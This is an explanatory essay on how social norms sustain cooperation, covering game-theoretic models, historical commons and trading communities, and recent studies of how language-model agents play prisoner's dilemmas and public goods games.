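Valerio Capraro, Joseph Halpern and Matjaž Perc propose that people care about an action's outcomes and also about the words used to describe it. If a word such as "cheat" makes defecting feel worse by an amount *m*, defecting is worth 3 − *m* against a cooperator and 1 − *m* against a defector, so cooperation is the dominant action when *m* is above 1. In this account, words can matter even when there is no partner's choice to predict, which an account based only on expectations doesn't allow. This fits the experiment in which moral names for the options increased cooperation, but renaming a dictator game has usually had little effect. To predict which words will matter, researchers would first need to measure how people react to particular words.

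### Asking a different question

Most of these models leave players with two equilibria and no reason to choose the better one. In a simpler game with the same problem, two people each press A or B. They get 2 each if both press A, 1 each if both press B, and nothing otherwise. Both outcomes where the players match are equilibria, because either player would lose by switching alone, even though pressing A seems obvious. Caring about the partner or about equality doesn't remove the B equilibrium, since the two players always earn the same amount.

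Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed theories of team reasoning, in which people solve such problems by asking "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" They find the best combination of actions for the group and do their part. In the button game, that means pressing A. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pair earns a total of 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so each should cooperate. A player who cared only about the total would cooperate even with a known defector. But in Sugden's version, people do their part only if they have reason to think that others are reasoning the same way. Players then need some sign that they belong to a team, which a name or a conversation might provide.

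Universalisation means judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone in the same position did it. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so a universaliser cooperates. John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium extends this idea to games in which people choose amounts. It is a situation in which no player would want everyone to raise or lower their amounts in the same proportion. In Ostrom's common pool, if each of the eight players invests *x* tokens, each gains

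18*x* − 2*x*²

beyond what the tokens would earn outside. This is largest when *x* is 4.5, for a total of 36, which is the best possible total for the group. Players who consider only a change in their own investment end up at 8 each.

People might give some weight to universalisation and some to their own payoff. Mintz and Fu (2024), in *How norms shape the evolution of prosocial behavior*, write this as

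(1 − *v*) × actual payoff + *v* × payoff if both players acted the same way.

In the running game, defecting against a cooperator is worth 3(1 − *v*) + *v*, or 3 − 2*v*, while cooperating is worth 2. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 2*v* and defecting is worth 1. Cooperating is better in both cases when *v* is above 1/2.

Mintz and Fu simulated populations in which strategies spread according to the material payoffs they earned. Universalisation and concern for the partner's payoff allowed cooperation to emerge in a wide range of prisoner's dilemmas, but a preference for matching the partner's action or payoff was not enough on its own. This is understandable, since two defectors also match each other. Yet people in experiments behave more like matchers than universalisers. Universalising a rule such as "cooperate with those who cooperate" would fit their behaviour better, but the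 model's prediction would then depend on which rule a person considers.

Virtual bargaining is the idea that people imagine what they would agree to if they could talk, and then act on that agreement. Two players in the prisoner's dilemma would presumably agree to cooperate. In a more cautious version, each player values an agreement at what they would get if their partner took full advantage of it. Agreeing to cooperate is then worth 0, less than the 1 each player gets from mutual defection, so both defect.

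The cautious version does better in the traveller's dilemma. If both travellers tacitly agree to claim 300 cents, either can cheat most profitably by claiming 299. The other then gets 294 when the reward and penalty *R* is 5, but only 119 when it is 180. Each can guarantee 180 by claiming the minimum, so high claims are acceptable only when *R* is 5. Most students chose accordingly. The theory's prediction for the prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on whether players trust the imagined agreement, and that trust needs its own explanation.

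### Allowing for mistakes

Perhaps people are selfish but choose imperfectly. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose better actions more often but not always, and they correctly anticipate how often others will err. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to

e^(λ × expected payoff).

Players choose at random when λ is 0 and make fewer mistakes as λ grows. Defecting in the running game always earns 1 more than cooperating, so the probability of cooperating is 1/(1 + e^λ). That is 50 percent when λ is 0, 27 percent when it is 1 and 12 percent when it is 2.

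This approach explains why the size of a loss matters even when it doesn't affect which action is best. If the other traveller claims 300, lowering one's own claim to 299 gains only 4 cents when *R* is 5, but 179 cents when *R* is 180. Travellers often miss a gain of 4 cents, and once many of them make high claims, it becomes sensible for others to do the same.

Mistakes alone cannot explain the Californian results. A λ of about 0.7 reproduces the 23 percent who cooperated when *x* was 3, but it predicts 25, 29 and 33 percent for the other three games, which is far too low. No λ can explain why a majority cooperated when *x* was 5 or 6, because even random players cooperate only half the time. The model also predicts larger contributions to a public good when each token returns 0.8 instead of 0.4, because a contributor then loses less. But people who decided only once gave about the same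 in both cases. Researchers can combine mistakes with fairness or norms, which improves the fit but adds another number to estimate.

### Can these models be wrong?

Adding terms to utility revives the objection that theorists can fit any behaviour if they choose the preferences after observing it. In *Accounting for Social Preferences*, Abrams (2015) examines a version of this objection from the game theorist Ken Binmore, who considers social preferences "vacuous and circular". Abrams argues that the objection relies on an ambiguity in how theorists state those preferences.

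Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the literature on inequality aversion as a case study in poor scientific practice. They accused Fehr and Schmidt of changing their parameters to suit new data. In three later studies of contracts, Fehr and Schmidt and their co-authors had replaced the four types of people with two, treating 60 percent as selfish and giving the other 40 percent an α of 2 and a β of 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that four types made the calculations too tedious, that they had used the same two types in all three studies, and that they had not designed those studies to test the theory. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the simplification, but it also means the studies provide little independent support for the original numbers.

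The formula makes predictions that could fail. Fehr and Schmidt compare the ultimatum game with a market in which several proposers make offers to one responder, who can take only the best. Their model predicts that a proposer will never offer more than half in the ultimatum game. In the market, it predicts that proposers will offer everything, however fair-minded they are, because anyone who holds out for an equal split loses to someone who offers more. Experiments in four countries found roughly this pattern. The results of the Californian prisoner's dilemmas and the computer-generated offers contradict the model, so it does not fit every result.

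Fehr and Schmidt raised the same objection to Binmore and Shaked's preferred approach, which explains behaviour by the norms that people bring into the laboratory. They argued that a theorist who does not specify the possible norms, or how a setting evokes one of them, can pick a norm that fits the result after seeing it.

Binmore (2010), in *Social norms or social preferences?*, proposes that norms evolved to select equilibria in games that economists seldom study in laboratories. People may bring these norms to an experiment and gradually learn what earns them the most there. Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, explains how a norm of fairness could survive such learning among selfish people. In the example, proposers have 4 euros and can offer 2 or 1. Suppose 90 percent of proposers offer 2 and 90 percent of responders refuse 1. A proposer who makes the low offer expects only 0.30 euros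 instead of 2, and quickly learns not to. A responder who starts accepting low offers gains only 0.10 euros on average, because low offers are rare. Responders therefore learn so slowly that low offers may disappear before responders lose their willingness to refuse them.

In their rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked point out that around 90 percent of people defect in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas after about ten trials. This supports the learning explanation, as does the evidence that learning about payoffs drives much of the decline in public goods games. Eckel and Gintis reply that people continue to reject low offers and pay to fine others when they have nothing to gain later. They cite an experiment in which people played ten ultimatum games against different partners, and rejections declined only when the stakes were very high, and then only slightly. But Andreozzi's example predicts that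 responders learn slowly, so ten rounds may be too few to settle the matter.

Measuring norms separately from behavior answers the objection that a norm can be found to fit any result, because the predictions can then turn out wrong. Krupka and Weber's ratings could have failed to predict what dictators did, and Bicchieri and Chavez's proposers could have used the coin equally often in every condition. However, Bicchieri and Sontuoso acknowledge that few studies directly measure what people think others expect of them. The ratings also do not explain why a setting evokes one norm rather than another, so researchers would have to collect new ratings in each new setting.

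### What a preference leaves out

Even a model that predicts behaviour correctly may miss why people behave that way. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Full-Stack Alignment*, a paper about aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value. They accept that theorists can write concern for others, or sensitivity to a norm, into a utility function, but they object that a ranking of options contains no information about the reasons for it or the social meaning of the options.

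An audience applauds to express appreciation. Clapping counts as appreciation because of a shared practice, whereas a rule against talking during the performance only regulates something people could do anyway. A modeller could give each person a small reward for clapping and predict the applause perfectly without representing the practice that gives clapping its meaning. In *Norms as Equilibria*, Lahno likewise doubts that a pure rational-choice theory can fully explain what makes norms binding.

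A penalty for accepting more than half would fit the refusals of generous offers among the Au and Gnau, but it leaves out why they refuse, which can matter for prediction. Someone who knew that a large gift creates a debt could guess that people might accept the same amount as repayment for an earlier favour, which the penalty alone gives no reason to expect.

Edelman and colleagues also object to treating every decision as an individual trying to get the best outcome. People may instead ask what their role requires, think as members of a group, or consider what would happen if everyone did the same. AI agents trained only to optimise individual preferences may fail to cooperate because they cannot reason in these ways. The argument is mainly conceptual: they do not test whether a richer representation predicts behaviour in social dilemmas better than measured norms do, and they describe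 their alternative, "thick models of value", as still mostly theoretical. In a game whose norms researchers have already measured, a single number for appropriateness may be enough. It is much less useful in a situation nobody has rated, where an agent has to work out what the norm requires from the reasons behind it.

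## Commons, ranchers and traders that cooperate by norms

Some communities have maintained norms of cooperation for generations. Their statutes, court records, lists of fines and letters, along with interviews, show what the rules were, who watched for breaches and what happened to people who broke them. The best-documented cases involve herders, irrigators, fishers, ranchers, merchants and warriors. In nearly all of them, a model of selfish players that ignores context predicts overuse, cheating or no cooperation.

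### Cows on a shared pasture

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Its families own their gardens, grain plots and hay meadows privately but share a summer pasture high above the village. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, draws on the anthropologist Robert Netting's research to explain how they have kept the pasture in good condition. The families face the dilemma Hardin described. Each extra cow brings its owner more cheese, so Hardin's model predicts that owners will keep adding cows.

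A rule written in 1517 forbade citizens to send more cows to the pasture than they could feed through the winter. Families grew their winter hay on their own land, which limited how many cows they could keep. Checking was easy because herdsmen looked after all the cows together, and the villagers counted them on arrival to work out each family's share of the cheese. A local official fined anyone who exceeded the limit and kept half the money, so he had a reason to look for violations. The cattle owners met every year, elected officials and owed maintenance work in proportion to the size of their herds.

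Hardin thought that herders needed either private property or state coercion. The people of Törbel had long experience of private property and used it for their plots. Netting argued that shared ownership suited the pasture better because such land has low, unreliable yields per hectare and is useful only over a large area.

The land has stayed productive for centuries, though the grazing rules may not be the only reason. Until the nineteenth century, late marriage, celibacy and emigration kept the population down. Ostrom reports that overgrazing is rare on other shared Swiss pastures too. Where it has happened, either the limits were too loose or several villages used one pasture without joint rules.

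### Taking turns with water

Farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, grow vegetables on small plots that get too little rain, so they depend on canals fed by the River Turia. A farmer who takes water out of turn in a dry season may save a whole crop, but leaves less for farmers further along the canal. Selfish farmers should steal whenever the water is worth more to them than the fine they can expect.

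When water was scarce, the branches of a canal received it in rotation. Farms along each branch then drew water in a fixed order, from the top of the branch to the bottom. Farmers could take as much as their crops needed, as long as they wasted none, but anyone who wasn't ready when the water arrived had to wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in greatest need got water first.

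The fixed order made theft easy to notice, because the farmers next in line waited by the canal and could see what those ahead of them did. Paid guards also patrolled for an elected official called a syndic, who had to farm land on the same canal. Accusations went to a water court that met on Thursdays outside the cathedral. The syndics of seven canals heard each case in public, without lawyers, and ruled on the spot. The syndic whose canal was involved took no part in the decision.

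Castellón had a similar irrigation system, and its surviving books of fines list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Ostrom used these figures to estimate roughly how often people stole water. She assumed that about 1,000 households each had 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or 25,000 chances in all, and compared that with about 200 recorded thefts. That is a rate of 0.8 percent, or 3.2 percent if the guards missed three out of every four thefts.

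The fines were too small to explain this honesty. The rules allowed heavy fines, but most offenders paid no more than a few pennies. They also faced public embarrassment, and about two thirds of those fined in a year did not appear in the book again.

Small fines may also have been useful. The Economic History Society's *Water Theft As Social Insurance* describes a study of trials in Mula, another self-governing irrigation community in Spain. The study argues that tolerating some thefts can make the community better off. A light fine lets a farmer whose crop is dying take water at a price they can afford. If fines were always light, though, farmers without an emergency would steal too. Heavier fines for repeat offenders discourage them but still let a farmer take water in an occasional emergency.

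Historians have disputed other parts of the Valencian story. Ostrom suggested that farmers there had governed themselves for at least 550 years and probably for close to 1,000. *Not only peasants* (2017) argues that the thirteenth-century Christian conquest broke any such continuity. It also points out that the communities included powerful landowners. In 1493, for example, the three deputies of one canal were all knights and lords. The article concludes that these communities are not good examples of institutional continuity or autonomous self-government. Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *Las huertas valencianas*, likewise calls for updating the accounts by Ostrom and the scholars she relied on. These objections make it harder to credit the results to a community of equals, but they don't undermine the evidence about mutual watching and small fines.

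### A rotation of fishing sites

In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers at Alanya, on the coast of Turkey, were competing for the best places to set their nets. They sometimes fought over these sites, and the competition raised everyone's costs. A model without norms predicts that the competition will continue, since a fisher who stops competing loses the good sites to others. *Reflections on the commons*, the first chapter of Ostrom's book, describes how members of the local cooperative solved the problem after more than ten years of trial and error.

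Each September, the fishers listed every licensed fisher and every usable site. The sites were spaced so that one boat's nets would not block fish from reaching the next. The fishers drew lots for starting places. From September to January, each boat moved one site east every day, and from then until May it moved one site west every day. The fish migrate along the coast and back during these months, so the rotation gave everyone a similar chance at them.

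The fishers hardly needed guards. The fisher whose turn it was at a good site would arrive early, so a cheat would run into the person they were cheating. Other fishers would support the victim because they wanted the same protection when their own turn came at a good site. The fishers settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse.

Officials could not easily have designed this system, because mapping the sites required years of fishing there. The rotation allocates fishing sites but does not by itself limit the total catch, so it is better evidence that users can end a costly conflict than that they can prevent overfishing.

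### Rules from outside

Two forests in the hills of Nepal show how much it can matter who makes the rules and who pays the guards. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) summarises Gautam and Shivakoti's comparison of them. In both, each household gains by taking more wood than the forest can replace, so the standard prediction is overuse. At Dhulikhel, the municipality banned all harvesting, even of the fallen twigs and leaf litter that villagers had traditionally gathered for fuel and animal bedding. The local authorities paid the guards, and villagers had no part in supervising them. Many people ignored the ban, guards enforced it poorly, and by the end of the study people were taking too much wood, as predicted. At Jylachitti, households hired and paid two guards themselves and checked their work, and the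 forest did better.

*Reflections on the commons* uses a game between two herders to explain how official enforcement can fail. Each earns 10 if both limit their herds and 0 if neither does. If only one does, that herder loses 1 and the other earns 11. If an authority fines overgrazers 2 and never makes mistakes, a herder who overgrazes while the other holds back earns 9 instead of 10, so both limit their herds.

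A distant authority will make mistakes, however. Let *y* be the probability that it fines a herder who overgrazes, and *x* the probability that it wrongly fines one who doesn't. Restraint pays only if

10 − 2*x* > 11 − 2*y*, or *y* − *x* > 0.5.

The condition is the same if the neighbour overgrazes. An authority that judges each herder correctly 70 percent of the time has a *y* of 0.7 and an *x* of 0.3, so it does not meet the condition. Both herders overgraze and often pay fines, so they average −1.4 each, compared with 0 without an authority. A fine of 4 would restore cooperation, but each innocent herder would then lose an average of 1.2 to mistaken fines. Herders who see one another's animals every day can make fewer mistakes and manage with smaller penalties.

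Governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India nationalised forests that villages had regulated for generations, because they assumed villagers could not manage them. In some countries, the new agencies could not afford enough foresters and paid those they hired so badly that many took bribes. As a result, forests that had been open only to villagers became open to everyone.

In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom (2000) reports Wai Fung Lam's broader comparison of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmer-governed systems were in better condition, delivered more water and produced larger harvests than government ones, even though many farmers built with mud, trees and stones. Lam controlled for differences in size and terrain, but farmers may still have kept control of the systems that were easiest to run. The comparison therefore doesn't show that handing a government canal over to farmers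 would improve it.

Outside enforcement can also weaken a community's own norms. Ostrom suspects that weak outside enforcement may be the worst arrangement, because it discourages people from developing norms while cheats still have a good chance of escaping punishment. In an experiment in three Colombian villages, imperfectly enforced outside rules led to less cooperation than letting people talk to each other.

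### Ostrom's eight principles

The rules in Ostrom's long-lived cases differed greatly, but she found eight "design principles" that most of them shared. Cox and colleagues tested these principles against 77 cases from later research, recording whether each community had managed its resource successfully and whether each principle was present. They split three principles in two. The totals below vary because many case studies lacked enough information about some principles.

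| Principle in plain words | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1b. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2a. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2b. People who contribute more receive more | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help to change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
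| 4a. Somebody monitors the users and the resource | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties depend on how serious an offence is and on its context | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Small groups work within larger organisations | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

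Every principle was more common in successes than in failures, and the link was statistically significant for all but the last. Most successful communities had monitors, but so did more than a third of the failures. Almost none of the failures had monitors who answered to the users, as at Dhulikhel.

We cannot conclude from these numbers that adopting a principle would rescue a failing commons. In a study of 95 Indian forests, for example, Agrawal and Chhatre found that those with guards were in worse condition, and concluded that villagers tended to hire guards when a forest was already in trouble. A similar problem could inflate the results for other principles, because a community that gets along well may find it easier both to hold meetings and to look after its forest. Cox and colleagues also relied on each original author's judgement of success and did not have a second person code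 every case.

Some researchers object to particular principles. Herding groups in the African Sahel, for example, negotiate access to overlapping areas as conditions change, so a fixed boundary could do harm. In part of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred spending time reaching agreement over water to imposing penalties. Other researchers think the list leaves out important causes. Several studies found that cooperation weakened when people gained better access to markets, perhaps because they depended less on the shared resource. Cox and colleagues recommend treating the principles as conditions that make success more likely, and doubt that any fixed list will work everywhere.

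The principles also don't explain why a group would go to the trouble of making rules in the first place. In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom suggests that a user will support new rules only if

*D* > *C*₁ + *C*₂ + *C*₃.

Here *D* is how much better off the user expects to be under the new rules. The costs are the effort of agreeing on the rules (*C*₁), the short-term cost of changing how the user harvests (*C*₂), and the long-term cost of monitoring and running the system (*C*₃). Users have little to gain while a resource is plentiful, or once they have nearly destroyed it. Trust, and experience in other local organisations, reduce the costs. A group can adopt new rules when the condition holds for enough users to pass them under its decision procedure. If a majority or a small elite can decide, the rules may leave everyone else worse off.

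### Stray cattle in Shasta County

Norms can also guide people who have a full legal system available. Ranchers in Shasta County, in northern California, face a dilemma over stray cattle. Watching a herd and repairing fences costs the owner money, but when cattle stray, the neighbours suffer much of the damage. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed residents in the 1980s and reported his findings in *Order without Law* (1991).

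The law differed from one part of the county to another. In "closed range", owners were liable for the damage their cattle did. In "open range", they generally didn't have to pay if the cattle wandered onto unfenced land. We would therefore expect selfish owners in open range to let their cattle roam unless somebody pays them not to.

Ronald Coase had used straying cattle to argue in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that, when bargaining costs nothing, liability law affects who pays for a fence but not whether it gets built. Suppose that cattle would destroy 50 dollars of crops a year and that a fence would cost 30 dollars a year. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he will build the fence to avoid paying for the crops. If he isn't, the farmer will pay for the fence.

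Ellickson found that the law made little difference to how neighbours dealt with stray cattle, much as Coase predicted, but that it didn't decide who paid for the damage either. Residents of both open and closed range believed that owners should control their cattle and put right any damage. Many didn't know what the law required, and neighbours hardly ever bargained over their legal rights.

Most people put up with minor damage. Someone who found a stray cow would typically phone the owner and perhaps feed the animal until the owner came for it. Neighbours lent each other equipment, shared water and helped in emergencies, and each kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. When a cow strayed, its owner owed the neighbour a little more and could make up for it with a favour, but offering money often seemed unneighbourly.

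Neighbours would first gossip about a rancher who let these debts build up, a serious penalty for someone who expected to live there for decades. If that failed, the victim might threaten the rancher's animals, drive them somewhere inconvenient or even injure or kill them, although this was illegal. Victims sometimes asked for money but rarely sued a neighbour. Other residents kept watch as they went about their work.

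From this and other evidence, Ellickson hypothesised that close-knit groups develop norms that maximise their members' total welfare in everyday dealings with one another. He called a group "close-knit" if its members all have some informal power over each other and information about people's behaviour spreads easily. For example, Shasta neighbours usually shared the cost of a boundary fence according to how many animals each kept. A California statute called for equal shares, but under the norm the person who gained more from the fence paid more.

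The hypothesis is limited to everyday matters inside such groups. When a car hit a cow on a highway, the driver was usually an insured stranger, and the parties turned to the law. The hypothesis also concerns the members' total welfare, so a norm can fit it and still be unfair to some members or harm outsiders. For example, the nineteenth-century whalers Ellickson studied had norms that settled quarrels over who owned a harpooned whale but did nothing to stop them from killing too many whales.

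Researchers also have difficulty testing whether a norm maximises welfare, because they seldom know how well the alternatives would have worked. In Boyd and Richerson's model, punishment can support wasteful rules as easily as useful ones, so the model gives no reason to expect groups always to reach the best norm. Ellickson's account of Shasta County is more persuasive as a description of how neighbours keep order than as evidence that their norms could not be improved.

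### Diamond dealers

Diamond dealers often hand over stones on credit or for inspection, and a dishonest buyer could refuse to pay or deny that the deal took place. If a buyer and seller met only once, a selfish buyer would cheat and a selfish seller, expecting this, would refuse to give credit. Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) explains how dealers in New York were able to trade on a handshake.

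The dealers' club treated a spoken agreement as binding once both sides said "mazel und broche", meaning luck and blessing. Members promised to bring disputes to the club's arbitrators instead of a court. The arbitrators could order payment, impose fines, and suspend or expel a member. They kept cases confidential as long as the losing side paid. If a dealer refused to pay, the club told diamond exchanges around the world, which could end the dealer's career.

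Dealers constantly exchanged information about one another's reliability. Many also came from families that had worked in the trade for generations and belonged to the same Orthodox Jewish communities, so a cheat could lose friends and standing as well as business. But courts could still enforce an arbitrator's decision. Bernstein's evidence shows that reputation and private arbitrators can replace most lawsuits, but not that the trade would survive without courts.

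### Merchants and their agents overseas

Avner Greif argued that the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century, relied on reputation in a similar way. Many of their letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. The traders sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could steal some of the proceeds and blame low prices or damaged cargo. In a single transaction, a selfish agent would steal, so no merchant would hire one.

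In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), Greif proposed that the traders shared a rule of hiring one another as agents and refusing to hire anyone who had cheated a member. Suppose an agent earns 10 a year and could steal 30. If only the victim stops hiring him and he finds other work after a year, he loses 10 in wages and comes out 20 ahead. If every member refuses to hire him and he would otherwise have worked for ten more years, he loses 100 in wages, which is more than he stole. Merchants shared news about agents by letter, so they could monitor agents in ports they rarely visited.

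In Greif's account, a selfish merchant does better to honor a boycott of this kind than to hire a capable cheat. An agent with a bad name expects little work from other members, so he has less to lose and will steal again unless the new employer pays him more than an honest agent would need. The boycott therefore costs its members little, and they have little reason to leave the punishment to others, which is known as second-order free-riding.

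Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie rejected this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They went back to the letters and found little evidence that the traders had punished cheats collectively. They found that merchants took disputes to court, formed partnerships that courts could enforce, and did business with people outside the supposed coalition. In their view, reputation supported the law, as it did for many other medieval merchants.

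Greif replied the same year that they had misread important documents. He argued that most agents worked under informal arrangements and that the letters rarely mention lawsuits over agents' conduct, so courts could have played only a minor part.

Counting lawsuits or boycotts cannot easily settle this dispute, because if the threat of either kept agents honest, merchants would seldom need to carry it out. The surviving letters are also a small and accidental sample. They support the claim that merchants cared about reputation and shared information about it, but they are weak evidence that reputation kept agents honest without courts. The New York diamond trade is a safer example because Bernstein could read its rules and talk to the people who used them.

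### Warriors who barely know each other

All these groups except the largest irrigation communities were small enough for members to know many of the others. In *Punishment Sustains Large-Scale Cooperation in Prestate Warfare* (2011), Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied cooperation on a larger scale among the Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa who have no central political authority and sometimes raid neighbouring peoples for cattle.

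Mathew and Boyd collected information on 88 raids. A typical raiding party had several hundred men, most of whom were not related and did not see each other daily. Each man risked death, but a single warrior hardly affected the outcome, and the wider community shared the benefits of a successful raid. A selfish man would therefore stay at home, turn back on the way or hang back when the fighting started.

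Some men deserted or acted like cowards, and others in the party noticed. After they returned, people discussed what had happened, and the offender's community decided whether to punish him. Men of his own age group might tie him to a tree and beat him, or make him give up an animal. Because they acted together and with the community's approval, no one had to confront the offender alone.

The Turkana number about half a million, too many for everyone to know everyone else, but the system works as long as each warrior belongs to a local group that will hear about his behaviour and can punish him. The study relies on what people remembered and were willing to say about raids, and it cannot show how many men would have joined them without the threat of punishment. It is still good evidence that a large population without a state can punish free-riders.

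### Shared conditions

Six conditions recur in these cases, although not every case meets all of them. One is that people know who belongs to the group and therefore who has to follow its rules. The members were citizens in Törbel, licensed fishers in Alanya and club members in the diamond trade. In each group, someone who broke the rules could not easily return as a stranger.

Behaviour is also visible to people who have a reason to care about it. Some of the best rules, such as the fixed order on the Valencian canals and the rotation at Alanya, made it visible almost automatically. Merchants could not watch their agents in person and depended on letters, which is one reason historians still disagree about what kept those agents honest.

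Penalties usually start small and take little effort to impose. Ostrom describes Japanese villages whose patrols could demand cash and sake from people caught in the shared forest out of season. Villages could also confiscate offenders' tools and horses and, in the worst cases, banish them. One patrolman found 30 people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles before the official opening day because they feared losing their vegetable crops. The village made them give money to the school instead of imposing the usual penalty of sake. This light penalty upheld the rule without making enemies of people who normally obeyed it.

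In several cases, the person who enforced the rule gained from doing so. The official at Törbel kept half of each fine, accusers at Castellón received a third, and a fisher who drove off an intruder got his site back. Such rewards reduce second-order free-riding.

Many of the groups also gave ordinary members a say in the rules, but far from all did. In the irrigation community at Alicante, farmers needed at least 1.8 hectares of land to vote in the assembly, and 63 percent of farms were smaller than 1 hectare. Shasta residents never voted on their norms. Having a say seems to help. In a study of 48 irrigation systems in India that Ostrom cites, canals were in worse repair where farmers thought a local elite had made the rules.

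Finally, people in these groups lose a lot by leaving. A herder would give up land and grazing rights, and a diamond dealer would lose a reputation that took years to build. Gossip and small fines can work because members have to live with the consequences. The same penalties would do little to someone who could move to another group under a new name.

### Survivors and outsiders

Ostrom chose her best-known cases because they had lasted, the youngest for more than 100 years. Such a sample can mislead, because if 100 villages had adopted the same rules and 90 had failed, a study of the ten survivors would find those rules in every one. The review by Cox and colleagues is stronger evidence because it includes failures, but researchers may still be more likely to study communities with interesting institutions. Groups that tried to make rules and gave up after a year probably left few records.

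An arrangement that lasted a long time was also not necessarily fair or efficient. Ostrom doubted that the users she studied had found the best possible solutions. People with little power may follow a rule because they cannot change it or easily leave, so compliance can be high even when they are being exploited.

The boundaries that make cooperation easier also keep people out. At Törbel, articles signed in 1483 denied outsiders any right to the pasture, even if they bought land in the village. A trading network that relies on family and religious ties can be nearly impossible for an equally honest stranger to join. The Turkana case is harsher still, because the warriors cooperate to take other people's cattle.

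## What language-model agents do in the same games

Researchers have tested language models in many of the games from earlier sections by describing the game in text, asking the model for a choice, and adding the results to the text before the next round. Some models defect almost every time, others cooperate more than people usually do, and a single model can do both in different versions of a dilemma. As a group, language-model agents therefore resemble neither selfish equilibrium players nor people.

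### From GPT-3.5 to reasoning models

Early chat models were often generous. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 (2022) cooperated in 65 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and people in 37 percent. In a 2024 study by Fontana and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (2023) kept cooperating with opponents who defected up to about 30 percent of the time. GPT-4 (2023) was an early exception. In repeated games run by Akata and colleagues, it defected in every later round once its opponent had defected. Many models are no longer so cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, although the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes models as "surprisingly cooperative" in that game.

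The first clear sign of a change came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a 15-round public goods game, adapted from Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's 2006 experiment with people. In each round, every agent first joined one of two groups, only one of which let members reward and fine each other. Each agent then decided how many of 20 tokens to put into its group's pot, which grew by 60 percent before the members shared it equally. In the group with sanctions, an agent could then spend 1 token to give another member 1 token or take away 3. Agents could not talk, and their labels changed every round so they could not track one another. The instructions did not tell them what to aim for.

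| Model | Released | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 74% | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 72% | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 69% | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | January 2025 | 63% | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | January 2025 | 55% | 100% | 0% |
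| o3-mini, low reasoning | January 2025 | 46% | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 46% | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 27% | 28% | 69% |

The five rows for o1 and o3-mini average 48 percent, compared with 77 percent for the other four models. Groups of o1-mini agents gradually stopped contributing, and the agents wrote that free-riding would maximise their own earnings. At its low and medium settings, o3-mini mostly kept giving about the same amount whatever happened.

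People in the 2006 experiment contributed 92 percent on average, and only Llama-3.3-70B matched them. People gave each other about five fines for every three rewards, but every model, including Llama-3.3-70B, rewarded more often than it fined. GPT-4o almost never fined anyone.

These results do not show that reasoning causes free-riding. All the reasoning models came from one company, OpenAI, and two of the five rows (o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting) come from a single run each. o3-mini also contributed more when it reasoned more, the reverse of what the paper's title suggests.

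Cooperation rates in later models have moved in different directions depending on who made them. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew how many rounds there would be. The table shows how often successive small models from two companies cooperated against the same range of opponents.

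| OpenAI | Cooperation | Google | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini (July 2024) | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini (August 2025) | 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 56.8% |

Four larger Claude models from Anthropic, released between September 2025 and February 2026, cooperated in 69 to 72 percent of their choices. So not all newer models free-ride. But the larger models played only against scripted opponents, with one trial per condition, so their rates are not directly comparable with those in the table. Affonso's human benchmark of 37 percent is not comparable with either set of rates, because it comes from games that people played once.

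Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. Its overall cooperation rate of 71.5 percent therefore depends as much on the scripted opponents as on the model.

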